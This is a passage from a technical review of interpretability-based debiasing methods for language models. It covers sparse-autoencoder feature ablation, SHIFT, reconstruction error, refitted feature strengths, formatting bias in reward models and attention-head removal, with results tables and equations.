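|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 94.9%, 0.910 | 87.3%, 0.686 |
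| Names | Attribution | 92.9%, 0.599 | 88.0%, 0.644 |
| Names | Correlation | 95.2%, 1.125 | 87.5%, 0.656 |
| Names | Both | 95.1%, 1.784 | 87.5%, 0.688 |
| Occupations | Attribution | 94.3%, 0.700 | 87.3%, 0.662 |
| Occupations | Correlation | 81.1%, 1.011 | 87.6%, 0.690 |
| Occupations | Both | 94.6%, 0.911 | 87.5%, 0.693 |

For race, ablating the attribution features found on names reduced bias by 34.2% and name accuracy by 2.1%. For gender, it reduced bias by 6.1% and raised name accuracy by 0.8%. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes depend on mechanisms specific to each task rather than on general markers of race or gender.

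The race result is stronger than the gender result, although it varied by occupation. Bias fell sharply for sheriffs and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters. The gender result comes almost entirely from cook, CEO and supervisor, whose scores fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. Together they account for 0.041 of the 0.042 average fall across all 41 occupations, so the edit left the gender stereotype unchanged for most of them.

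It is also unclear what the removed features represent. The most influential ones responded to dates and numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, which it associates with particular groups. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model produce a list in the required format. Consistent with this, attribution edits raised output perplexity by 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation edits. But the most effective race edit raised it by only 3.4%, so damaged formatting probably doesn't explain its effect.

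Removing features that correlated with race labels on occupations reduced recall the most. Name accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.1%, and the bias increased by 11%. A feature that is active whenever race is relevant probably also helps the model recognise race in names, whether or not it contributes to the stereotype.

### Prior collapse in the education task

The ranking of the two methods reversed for education. Removing attribution features increased the bias score by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, while removing correlation features reduced it by about 31%, to 1.172.

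Shan and Mueller call the failure *prior collapse*. After the attribution edit, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. It had assigned counsellors a master's degree in 75% of cases and a bachelor's in the rest, but now assigned them a bachelor's in 86% and high school in 14%. For teachers, the share of bachelor's answers rose from 75% to 100%.

For example, suppose the model's score for "Bachelor" starts 1 point ahead for every job, and its knowledge of counsellors adds 2 points to "Master". If an edit removes those 2 points, the model answers "Bachelor" for counsellors. It has lost the information that distinguishes one job from another and falls back on its most common answer. If bias is measured against an even split, the same loss could reduce measured bias when the default is balanced, or increase it when the default is a single group.

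The success of the correlation edit is less clear than its score suggests. Before the edit, the model always gave lawyers a doctoral degree, which is reasonable because US lawyers normally need a professional doctorate. Afterwards, it gave them one only 43% of the time and otherwise answered with a bachelor's or master's degree. About 12% of its answers for teachers became "High school". KL can fall when answers spread out, even if they become less accurate. Name accuracy is a check on this in the race and gender tasks, but the education task has no equivalent.

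The edits also affected biases they did not target. Removing attribution features for gender in occupations increased the education score by 34%. Removing the attribution features for education lowered gender and race bias by nearly 10% each. This reduced gender bias more than the best gender edit did.

### Does the result carry over?

When Shan and Mueller asked the model for the label before the word instead of after it, every race edit reduced name accuracy and increased bias. This may be partly because the attribution score always targets the second item in a pair, which in this format is the name or occupation. The features it selects therefore help the model write that word and may have little to do with choosing the label.

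Results were encouraging on Winogender, a more natural test with 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun contradicts the occupation's stereotype. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 fell only slightly, from about 83.0% to 82.3%. We would expect this pattern if the model relied less on stereotypes. However, removing the other feature sets worked almost as well, giving 78.3–78.9%, so this test gives little reason to prefer attribution. The edit removed about 2,100 features, 100 from every second layer, so removing random features would have been a useful comparison.

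The experiments provide little evidence about other model families. Existing SAEs for Llama gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. In Gemma 2 2B, gender bias fell by about 24% with no loss of name accuracy. However, the model recognised race from names only 61.8% of the time, so its race results are hard to interpret.

### SHIFT and the deletion of gendered words

Shan and Mueller used a formula to choose the features in their experiments. Marks and colleagues relied on human judgement in SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method they first presented in 2024. They aimed to remove a shortcut from a classifier without labelled examples that reveal it.

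They used biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations for the biased set.
2. Use attribution to find the SAE features that contribute most to its answers.
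3. Have a person inspect each feature and mark those irrelevant to the profession.
4. Set the marked features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased set, with the features still off.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B. The table's columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender (50% would mean no relation), and profession accuracy for the worst of the four groups. Each cell gives the Pythia result, then the Gemma result.

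| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9, 67.7 | 87.4, 81.9 | 24.4, 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8, 67.3 | 87.5, 82.3 | 24.4, 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5, 76.0 | 54.0, 51.5 | 76.0, 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1, 95.0 | 52.0, 52.4 | 89.0, 92.9 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5, 65.1 | 73.2, 84.3 | 41.5, 5.6 |
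| Trained on balanced data | 93.0, 95.0 | 49.4, 50.6 | 91.9, 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced labels. The neurons that carried gender also carried profession. In Gemma, profession accuracy was only 76% after the features were removed, but retraining the classifier raised it to 95%. Retraining only adjusted the classifier's weights, so the information about profession must have survived the removal.

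Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Pythia experiment with features from different layers. Removing features from every layer raised accuracy from 59% to 88%, and removing only those of the word embeddings raised it to 86%. An embedding feature depends on a single token, so removing a "she" feature there is close to deleting the word, which makes the task easier than it looks.

Critics then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on Pythia's layer 1. It reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group, which equals SHIFT with retraining. Deletion gave only 86.5% on layer 4, which SHIFT used, so it matches SHIFT only when the layer can be chosen freely. Still, anyone who knows that gender is the problem can get the same result on this task without an SAE.

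Marks accepted this criticism but separated the question of whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it is better than simpler methods. SHIFT could have failed to work as intended if ablation had left enough information for the retrained classifier to learn gender again, but this did not happen. Marks agreed that the experiment shows no advantage over simpler methods, and added that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting words. Marks considers the results without embedding features very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. One remaining advantage of SHIFT is that a person inspecting features may discover a shortcut nobody had suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the shortcut in advance.

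Marks suggested comparing the two methods on a task from Karvonen and colleagues, in which a classifier must separate the type of product in an Amazon review from the reviewer's opinion of it. Reviewers' opinions can't be reduced to a short list of words, so deletion should be harder on this task.

The biographies also can't show whether SHIFT would protect factual gender. Gender is irrelevant to the classifier's task, so removing all of it does no harm. But the features for "she" that SHIFT switches off carry factual gender, and a language model without them might no longer continue a sentence about a sister correctly.

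Karvonen and colleagues also devised a test closer to that problem. They trained a separate classifier for each of several related categories, removed the features most important to one classifier, and measured how much more its accuracy fell than the others' did. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs separated the categories better than the standard design. Running the test with stereotyped and factual gender as two of the categories would directly measure how well an SAE separates them.

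### Where features fail to match concepts

Feature ablation works best when one feature represents the whole bias and nothing else, but an SAE often divides a concept among several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words beginning with a capital "L" and a small "l". A gender stereotype could similarly split into features for nurses, secretaries and hairdressers, and removing one would leave the rest.

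Larger dictionaries are more likely to split a concept across several features, and a ranking of individual features may include only some of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice for steering. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the concept tended to be about equally effective, so adding them can help.

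*Absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activated on most words beginning with "S" but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word carried the first-letter information instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

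The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using one feature for each adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives an equally good reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only $1.41\lambda$. A combined feature can lower the loss this way whenever one property always implies another. In a simulation with four properties, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. If one occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general property stopped activating when both were present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

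Gender has the same structure, because every sister is female. If a model also adds stereotyped femaleness to every mention of a nurse, the SAE may encode "nurse" in the same way. The features for "nurse" and "sister" could then include the gender, and the general "female" feature could be inactive on both words. Ablating the general feature would leave both associations intact, while ablating the "nurse" feature would remove the stereotype along with much of what the model knows about nursing.

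Chanin and colleagues' control suggests a finer edit, which is to subtract only the gender part of the "nurse" feature:

$$x \mapsto x - f_i\,(d_i \cdot u)\,u$$

This would leave the sister sentence unchanged, since the "nurse" feature is inactive there. But it requires an estimate of the gender direction $u$, which brings back the problems of steering.

Making the dictionary smaller does not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues describe how an SAE with too few features merges properties that tend to occur together, an effect called *hedging*. Stereotyped and factual femaleness probably occur together, so a small dictionary could have a single feature for both. It may be hard to tell whether the SAE or the language model has merged them, and if the language model has, a better SAE would not help.

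A concept may also have no feature at all, in which case it remains in the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues found that removing this error from the residual stream severely disrupted a model's ability to match verbs to subjects, so the error can contain information that the model uses. Ablating features can't remove any part of a stereotype that is in the error.

Other features respond to more than one thing. Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected features of Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished stereotyped from other answers, and 139 of them had published descriptions. Of these, 123 fit the social category they were selected for. The other 16 were off-topic or responded to unrelated things. One, for example, promoted "OLD" but activated on computer code. Removing such a feature to reduce age bias could affect the model's ability to program instead.

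Standard quality scores do little to reveal these problems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal SAEs with versions that had some of their weights frozen at random values. Probes that used five features to detect a concept did only 3–8% worse with the frozen versions.

The most direct evidence on stereotypes comes from Tumurchuluun and colleagues, who removed features one at a time from four sets of SAEs and measured the change on SHADES, a multilingual stereotype benchmark. In Llama-Scope, a set trained on English text, bias fell in 62.5% of the tests, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 9.6%. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% at the usual 5% threshold. The other three sets had significant reductions in 1.8–4.3% of tests. Two of them had more than 10,000 active features per token, so they were hardly sparse and may not be a fair test.

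No feature in any set had a consistent effect across social categories, and the direction of the effect was unpredictable. Removing features selected for disability stereotypes increased the measured bias by 0.280 on average in Llama-Scope, but reduced it by 0.090 in Gemma 2 9B. A feature that is more active on stereotyped answers may therefore be counteracting the stereotype, in which case removing it would make the bias worse.

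## Reconstructing the activation after an edit

An SAE's features almost never add up exactly to the activation they describe. An experimenter who switches some of them off therefore has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features leave out. Write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $e$ is the error, and let $S$ be the set of removed features. *Full replacement* passes on only what the decoder produces from the remaining features:

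$$x \mapsto \hat{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

The *error-preserving* edit adds the error back:

$$x \mapsto \Big(\hat{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i\Big) + e \;=\; x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

The right-hand side is the subtraction that Tiwari and colleagues use. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reaches the same result by encoding the activation, setting the chosen strengths to zero, decoding, and adding the original error. If $S$ is empty, the error-preserving edit changes nothing, but full replacement still discards $e$.

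The two-direction example shows the damage this can do. Suppose an SAE has one feature along the bias direction $u$ and another along the recall direction $v$, 60° apart, but captures only three-quarters of the bias and two-thirds of the recall. For the sister who is a nurse, the activation is $2u + 3v$, the reconstruction is $1.5u + 2v$, and the error is $0.5u + v$. The table gives the bias reading first, then the recall reading.

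| Sentence | Unedited | Reconstruction, nothing ablated | Bias feature ablated, full replacement | Bias feature ablated, error preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| Sister | 1.5, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 3 |
| Sister who is a nurse | 3.5, 4 | 2.5, 2.75 | 1, 2 | 2, 3.25 |

On the plain sister sentence, the bias feature is off, so ablating it does nothing. Full replacement still lowers the recall reading from 3 to 2 because of the SAE's reconstruction error. Someone who compared only the unedited and final models would wrongly attribute this loss to the ablation. The error-preserving edit has the opposite problem on the nurse sentence, where it leaves a quarter of the bias in place.

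### Measuring the reconstruction on its own

Full replacement therefore needs a control, which is to run the model on the unedited reconstruction. The total effect of the edit then splits into two parts:

$$\text{edited} - \text{original} = (\text{reconstruction} - \text{original}) + (\text{edited} - \text{reconstruction})$$

For the plain sister's recall reading, this is $-1 = -1 + 0$.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls the first part the *splice cost* when it is measured by the model's loss. Across nine models, swapping in the reconstruction at one layer raised the loss by about 0.08 to 0.24 nats, an 8–27% rise in perplexity. Jahan's projection inside 20 attention heads raised GPT-2's perplexity by 6%. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but inserting an SAE without ablating anything can evidently harm a model's general performance as much as a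 complete debiasing edit.

Many papers report the cost as *loss recovered*, which looks more favourable:

$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.5, the reconstruction gives 2.7, and setting the whole activation to zero gives 10.5. The score is 97.5%. If the baseline were instead the average activation, with a loss of 4.5, the same SAE would score 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores computed with different baselines are not comparable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposed a more demanding measure, the amount of training compute needed to produce an equally good model. When the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE replaced the activation in GPT-4's residual stream, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

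An average over ordinary text can also miss severe damage to a particular ability. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied a model that answers questions about images, and its SAEs had loss-recovered scores close to those for text-only models. Replacing the activations at image tokens with SAE reconstructions barely affected the answers, but replacing them at every token reduced accuracy to near chance, probably because the test questions were unlike the SAEs' training data.

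*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a larger gap in a robot-control model. An SAE trained on the average of 50 action tokens explained over 95% of the variance, but writing its reconstruction back cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and handling it. Two other robot models tolerated this kind of averaging as long as the experimenters kept the reconstruction error. The control for debiasing should therefore include the sister sentences as well as ordinary text.

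The reconstruction can also improve a score. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), writing back the reconstruction gave a lower loss than the model's own activations. Separately trained SAEs for fixed layers did not reproduce the effect, so it may be specific to that design. Without the unedited reconstruction as a control, an experimenter could mistake an improvement from the reconstruction for an effect of removing a feature.

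Edits that preserve the SAE's reconstruction error are easier to interpret because they avoid the performance loss caused by replacing an activation with its reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed features that it had linked to tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. Each control removed the same number of other features, which activated about as often and as strongly. Because the edits kept the error, the drops in accuracy can't come from losing information that the SAEs failed to capture.

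### How much the error contains

The share of variance an SAE explains can greatly understate its error. In the middle layers of many models, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which comes from a few extreme values that depend little on the input. An SAE that rebuilds only this direction can score 99.9%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, the missing share was 12–33%. Information about gender probably lies outside the dominant direction, so the share missed there is more relevant than the total variance explained.

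SAEs released by other groups vary in how misleading the usual score is. Leaving out the dominant direction roughly doubles the unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer set, but raises it by only 2–5% for the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope.

One remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which preserves part of what the SAE would otherwise have to rebuild. In models where the direction is strong, this remedy reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44%.

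Larger SAEs leave less error, but with diminishing returns. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary of $w$ features, the unexplained share of the variance is approximately

$$0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves 31% unexplained, and one with 131,072 leaves 25%. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes, and a different kind of SAE might get below it.

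The error is also partly predictable. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of the activation predicted 15–72% of the variation in the error and 70–95% of the variation in its squared length. Engels and colleagues checked that this was not mainly because SAEs make strengths too low. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. When the researchers inserted the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separately, each raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so the model seems to use both.

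Some properties may stay in the error because of how SAEs are trained. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that training can leave out a property that varies widely while the dictionary's features are off. Capturing it would require a feature to be active on many more inputs, and the sparsity penalty for that can add more to the training loss than the error does. A stereotype that slightly affects almost every mention of a person could be such a property, but no one seems to have tested this.

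Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more predictable edit. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B to test how well the effects of changing features separately predicted the effect of changing several together. Across the three tasks, the correlation between reconstruction error and how often the prediction had the wrong sign was between −0.11 and −0.01. This is close to zero and, if anything, means that SAEs with lower error gave wrong-sign predictions slightly more often.

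### The strengths are also a choice

So far, the strengths $f_i$ have come from one quick pass through the SAE's encoder. One can instead keep the dictionary fixed and solve for the strengths that best fit each activation. A common method is *nonnegative least squares* (NNLS):

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \ge 0}\; \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \in A} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ is the set of features the encoder activated, so the refit changes their strengths without adding new ones. The refit has no sparsity penalty, so it also corrects strengths that the penalty made too low.

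O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder can't always find the right sparse code, even when a slower method can. This is a reason to consider a refit. In the example above, a refit would recover the true strengths of 2 and 3 for the sister who is a nurse. The error would vanish, and ablating the bias feature would leave exactly $3v$ with either kind of write-back.

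But a refit can also make the edit less selective, even as it improves the reconstruction. Suppose the encoder gave the bias feature its correct strength of 2 and missed the recall feature. An error-preserving ablation would subtract $2u$ and leave $3v$, as intended. NNLS can adjust only the bias feature, so it raises the strength to $x \cdot u = 3.5$, which accounts for some of the missing recall. The length of the error falls from 3 to 2.6, but the ablation now matches ordinary projection and leaves a recall reading of 2.25 instead of 3.

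This risk depends on the dictionary. In experiments with synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that refitting improved both the strengths and the reconstruction, but gave limited gains when the dictionary was poor. Two versions of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) differ on whether the encoder or the dictionary matters more. The conference paper attributes most of the error on unfamiliar combinations of properties to the encoder, and reports that solving for the strengths separately on each input helps even with an SAE's dictionary. The workshop version identifies the dictionary as the limiting factor.

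### What changes when the code changes

A refit changes only the size of an edit to a single feature, but it can also change the direction of an edit to several features, because some strengths rise relative to others. A larger effect on the answer after a refit may mean only that the edit was larger. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the encoder's strengths and NNLS strengths lead to the same behaviour when the edits are equally strong.

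They swapped information between sentences instead of deleting it. Most of the tests concerned the choice between "is" and "are" after phrases in which a second noun separates the subject from the verb. For each pair of phrases, they took a fixed group of features $G$ and added the difference in strengths to the second phrase's activation:

$$x_{\text{recipient}} \mapsto x_{\text{recipient}} + \sum_{i \in G} \big(f_i^{\text{donor}} - f_i^{\text{recipient}}\big)\, d_i$$

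This is an error-preserving edit, since everything outside the group stays in place. A *transfer* occurs when the donor's answer becomes more likely than the recipient's. The edit with the encoder's strengths served as the reference, and they rescaled the NNLS edit to match it in one of three main ways:

- *Total norm* gives the whole edit the same length as the reference, using one multiplier for all tokens.
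- *Positionwise norm* matches the length separately at each token.
- *Output divergence* uses one multiplier for all tokens, chosen so that the edit changes the next-token probabilities by the same total amount, measured by KL divergence.

On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the reference edit produced 175 transfers. With total norm matched, the NNLS edit lost 11 of these transfers and gained one on another input, and its effect on the two answers differed from the reference edit's by an average of 0.181 logits. With output divergence matched, the average difference was 0.021 logits, and every decision was the same as with the reference edit. In earlier tests with the same model and features, the reference edit typically moved the answers by 3.3 logits, so differences this small mattered only when the two answers were nearly tied.

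Most of the agreement on this task does not depend on including the two answers among the matched output probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues left out both answers and matched the rest, the average difference rose only to 0.029 logits, and the edit lost two transfers that the full match had preserved.

The three rules ranked differently on a small gender test in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts described an explicitly male or female worker, and the model chose between "himself" and "herself", so they tested factual gender rather than stereotypes. On the 24 inputs that all three rules could match, positionwise norm came closest to the reference, with an average difference of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for output divergence and 0.085 for total norm. The two edits pointed in almost the same direction (cosine 0.998) but distributed their strength differently across the tokens, which may explain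 why matching each token worked best. The sample was too small for a confidence interval, and the model and features differed from those in the Llama test, so the change in ranking may have nothing to do with gender.

Zhang and colleagues treat the encoder's code only as a reference and do not take agreement with it as a sign of correctness. Where the two codes disagree, the NNLS code could describe the model better. Matching output divergence requires running the reference edit on the same input, so it is useful for diagnosing disagreement but impractical for setting the strength of a new edit.

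A harder test on Gemma 2 9B used codes deliberately built to have the same active features as the encoder's code, reconstruct the activations at least as well, and give an edit of the same length at every token. On 478 inputs, these edits disagreed with the reference on 77 decisions, and the average difference was 0.752 logits. Rescaling the edits by output divergence reduced this to eight decisions and 0.028 logits. The codes were built to differ, so such disagreement is probably rarer in practice, but an experimenter can't choose between two codes by reconstruction error alone. It would be sensible to repeat a stereotype ablation with refitted strengths and check that the results hold on both the nurse and the sister sentences.

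These experiments also used inputs that the SAEs handled well. In Gemma 2 9B, the original model had to answer correctly and the reconstruction had to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and only 337 of 1,984 sentence pairs passed these checks. The codes might disagree more on the pairs that failed.

### Replacing or preserving

With full replacement, every later layer receives only a sum of known features. If a person has inspected those features and removed the biased ones, no stereotype can pass through in the SAE's error. SteerRM, a method for debiasing the reward models that score other models' answers, uses full replacement in early layers. However, full replacement discards any knowledge that the SAE did not capture, even on inputs with no bias to remove.

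Error preservation limits the edit to inputs where a removed feature is active. It is therefore the safer default for related recall, especially since evidence from language models and robots shows that the error often contains information a model needs. But the error may also contain part of the stereotype, which the edit would then leave in place. If a bias survives an error-preserving ablation, one could test for this by replacing the error in a nurse sentence with the error from a matching pilot sentence while leaving the features unchanged. A fall in the probability of "she" would show that the error contains some gender information, and the same test with "sister" and "brother" would show whether it also contains factual gender information.

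Neither choice protects against features that work only in combination. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found 38 to 106 features in each SAE that jointly rebuild the dominant direction. Each feature also points partly in other directions, but these parts normally cancel. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and can damage the model, even if that feature represents nothing in particular. Adding the error back does not help, because the edit subtracts the same vector either way. The paper recommends excluding features that overlap with the dominant direction before ranking the rest by importance. This excludes less than 4% of the features.

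A middle option is to keep the error but project the bias direction out of it. In the two-direction example, this gives the same bias readings as full replacement on all three sentences, but a recall reading of 2.75 instead of 2 on both sister sentences. However, it requires a separate estimate of $u$, and a poor estimate would remove some of the knowledge that keeping the error was meant to protect.

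## Comparisons of the methods on the same model

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because their models, biases and recall tests differ. A few studies have run two of the methods on the same model. These comparisons are fair only if each method is applied at a sensible strength, with similar tuning and equally good data, and most fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### SAE ablation and subtraction in reward models

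A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model on those scores. Many reward models have a learned bias towards formatting. They score an answer with headings, bullet points and bold type higher than the same words in plain text, so a language model trained on the scores may improve the formatting of its answers rather than their content.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE ablation with subtraction in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote 500 formatted answers and copied each one without the formatting, and both methods learned from these pairs.

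For SAE ablation, they averaged each feature's strength over an answer's tokens and took the difference between the formatted and plain versions. They ranked feature $j$ by

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the average difference, $\bar\sigma_j$ is how much it varies between pairs (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A feature therefore ranks highly if formatting strengthens it by a large and consistent amount. They set the ten highest-ranked features to zero and passed on the decoder's output, which is full replacement. For subtraction, they computed the average difference $d_\ell$ between formatted and plain activations at each target layer and replaced $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell - d_\ell$.

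The test was RM-Bench, in which a reward model must score a right answer higher than a wrong one. The wrong answer has better formatting in the hard split, and the right answer does in the easy split. Both have the same formatting in the normal split, so it measures the ability to judge content, which the edit should preserve. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
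|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SAE ablation | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Subtraction | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

SAE ablation raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard split and lowered it by about 1 point on the normal split. Subtraction left overall accuracy between 47.6% and 59.5%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues' baseline is too weak to support their conclusion that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

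The baseline subtracts the same vector from formatted and plain answers, so it doesn't reduce the difference between them. Suppose a formatted answer has a reading of 4 along the formatting direction and its plain copy has a reading of 0. Subtracting 4 from both gives 0 and −4, which still differ by 4. If the rest of the model were linear, its preference for formatting would not change. Projection would instead set both readings to 0.

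Any effect of the subtraction must therefore come from nonlinear processing in later layers, which receive unusual activations. The edit reversed the bias in two of the six models. Their accuracy was about 81% on the hard split and 21% on the easy split, so they chose the plainer answer about four times in five.

Subtracting at several layers probably made this worse, because fixed subtractions accumulate. Sun and colleagues did not scale the vector either. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how SAE ablation would compare with a tuned vector at one layer, or with a projection.

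The SAEs came from the base version of Llama, so before the SAE edit, Sun and colleagues checked whether the SAEs could reconstruct the reward models' activations. They replaced the activations with unedited reconstructions and measured the change in the reward score. In layers 0 to 9, the change stayed between 0.65 and 1.14. In later layers, reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the scores became erratic, so they limited the edit to layers 0 to 9.

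This restriction suits formatting because most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. The restriction could rule out the method for biases that depend on later layers, unless someone trains new SAEs on the reward model itself.

The check also does not establish whether the model still favors the same answers, because it measures only a change in score. The published results do not include the accuracy of the unedited reconstruction or a test with random features. The reconstruction could raise hard-split accuracy without any ablation if it loses some information about formatting.

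Most of the bias also remained. A model that ignored formatting and other style differences should do equally well on the easy and hard splits. The gap between them shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, which left about 70% of it. In the Skywork model, zeroing up to 50 features brought the splits closer together while normal-split accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%, so a stronger edit may be possible.

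The results depend heavily on which features are edited. Selecting Skywork's features with 1,000 pairs instead of 500 changed only one of the ten, but the hard-split gain fell from 9.2 to 6.8 points. Editing Skywork's features was selective in Skywork but did much more harm in Tulu, which has the same architecture and uses the same SAE. It raised Tulu's hard-split accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its normal-split accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Editing Tulu's own features raised hard-split accuracy only to 44.2% but left normal-split accuracy nearly unchanged at 73.6%.

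The method also worked in a reward model based on Gemma, where hard-split accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% and normal-split accuracy barely changed. A politeness test is less informative because it had only 200 questions. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a gain of ten correct answers.

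### Head removal and steering for national stereotypes

*BiasGym* compares head removal with steering on five stereotypes about nationalities, such as always being late or being good at maths. To make each stereotype easier to find, it first adds a token for an invented country to the model's vocabulary. It then trains only the vectors for this token, on 500 paragraphs that express the stereotype.

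One version of the method then zeroes the attention heads that most favour the stereotyped answer when the token appears. The other steers at a single layer by adding the average difference between activations on anti-stereotyped and stereotyped paragraphs. The tests replace the invented country with real ones, using about 500 prompts for each stereotype. A separate language model rates how stereotyped the answers are, from 0 to 3. When human raters could say which of two answers was more stereotyped, its ratings matched theirs 88% of the time.

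Each cell in the table gives the stereotype score and then, where given, accuracy on MMLU. The stereotype scores for both edits were measured with a prompt telling the model to avoid stereotypes, so the fair baseline is the prompt alone.

| Model | Unedited | Prompt alone | Heads removed | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49, 68% | 0.83 | 0.73, 65% | 0.57, 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34, 61% | 0.62 | 0.38, 56% | 0.47, 61% |
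| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79, 72% | 0.72 | 0.40, 70% | 0.46, 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15, 75% | 0.69 | 0.50, 74% | 0.47, 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12, 54% | 0.87 | 0.54, 54% | 0.56, 54% |

On average, the prompt lowered the score from 1.18 to 0.75, and adding either edit lowered it further to 0.51, so the prompt accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total reduction. FairSteer, which steers only when a detector fires, averaged 1.00, but that comparison is harder to interpret because *BiasGym* describes adding the prompt only to its own edits.

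Head removal and steering reduced stereotypes about equally, but head removal lowered MMLU scores by up to 5 points, while steering did not lower them. If anything, the tuning favoured head removal. *BiasGym* increased the number of removed heads until the stereotype score levelled off, but it did not tune the steering strength. It chose the steering layer by a classifier's accuracy and used the vector at its original length.

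Head removal also made Gemma and Mistral repetitive when their text was sampled with little randomness, so the experiments used more randomness for these two models. MMLU would not reveal this damage because its questions are multiple-choice.

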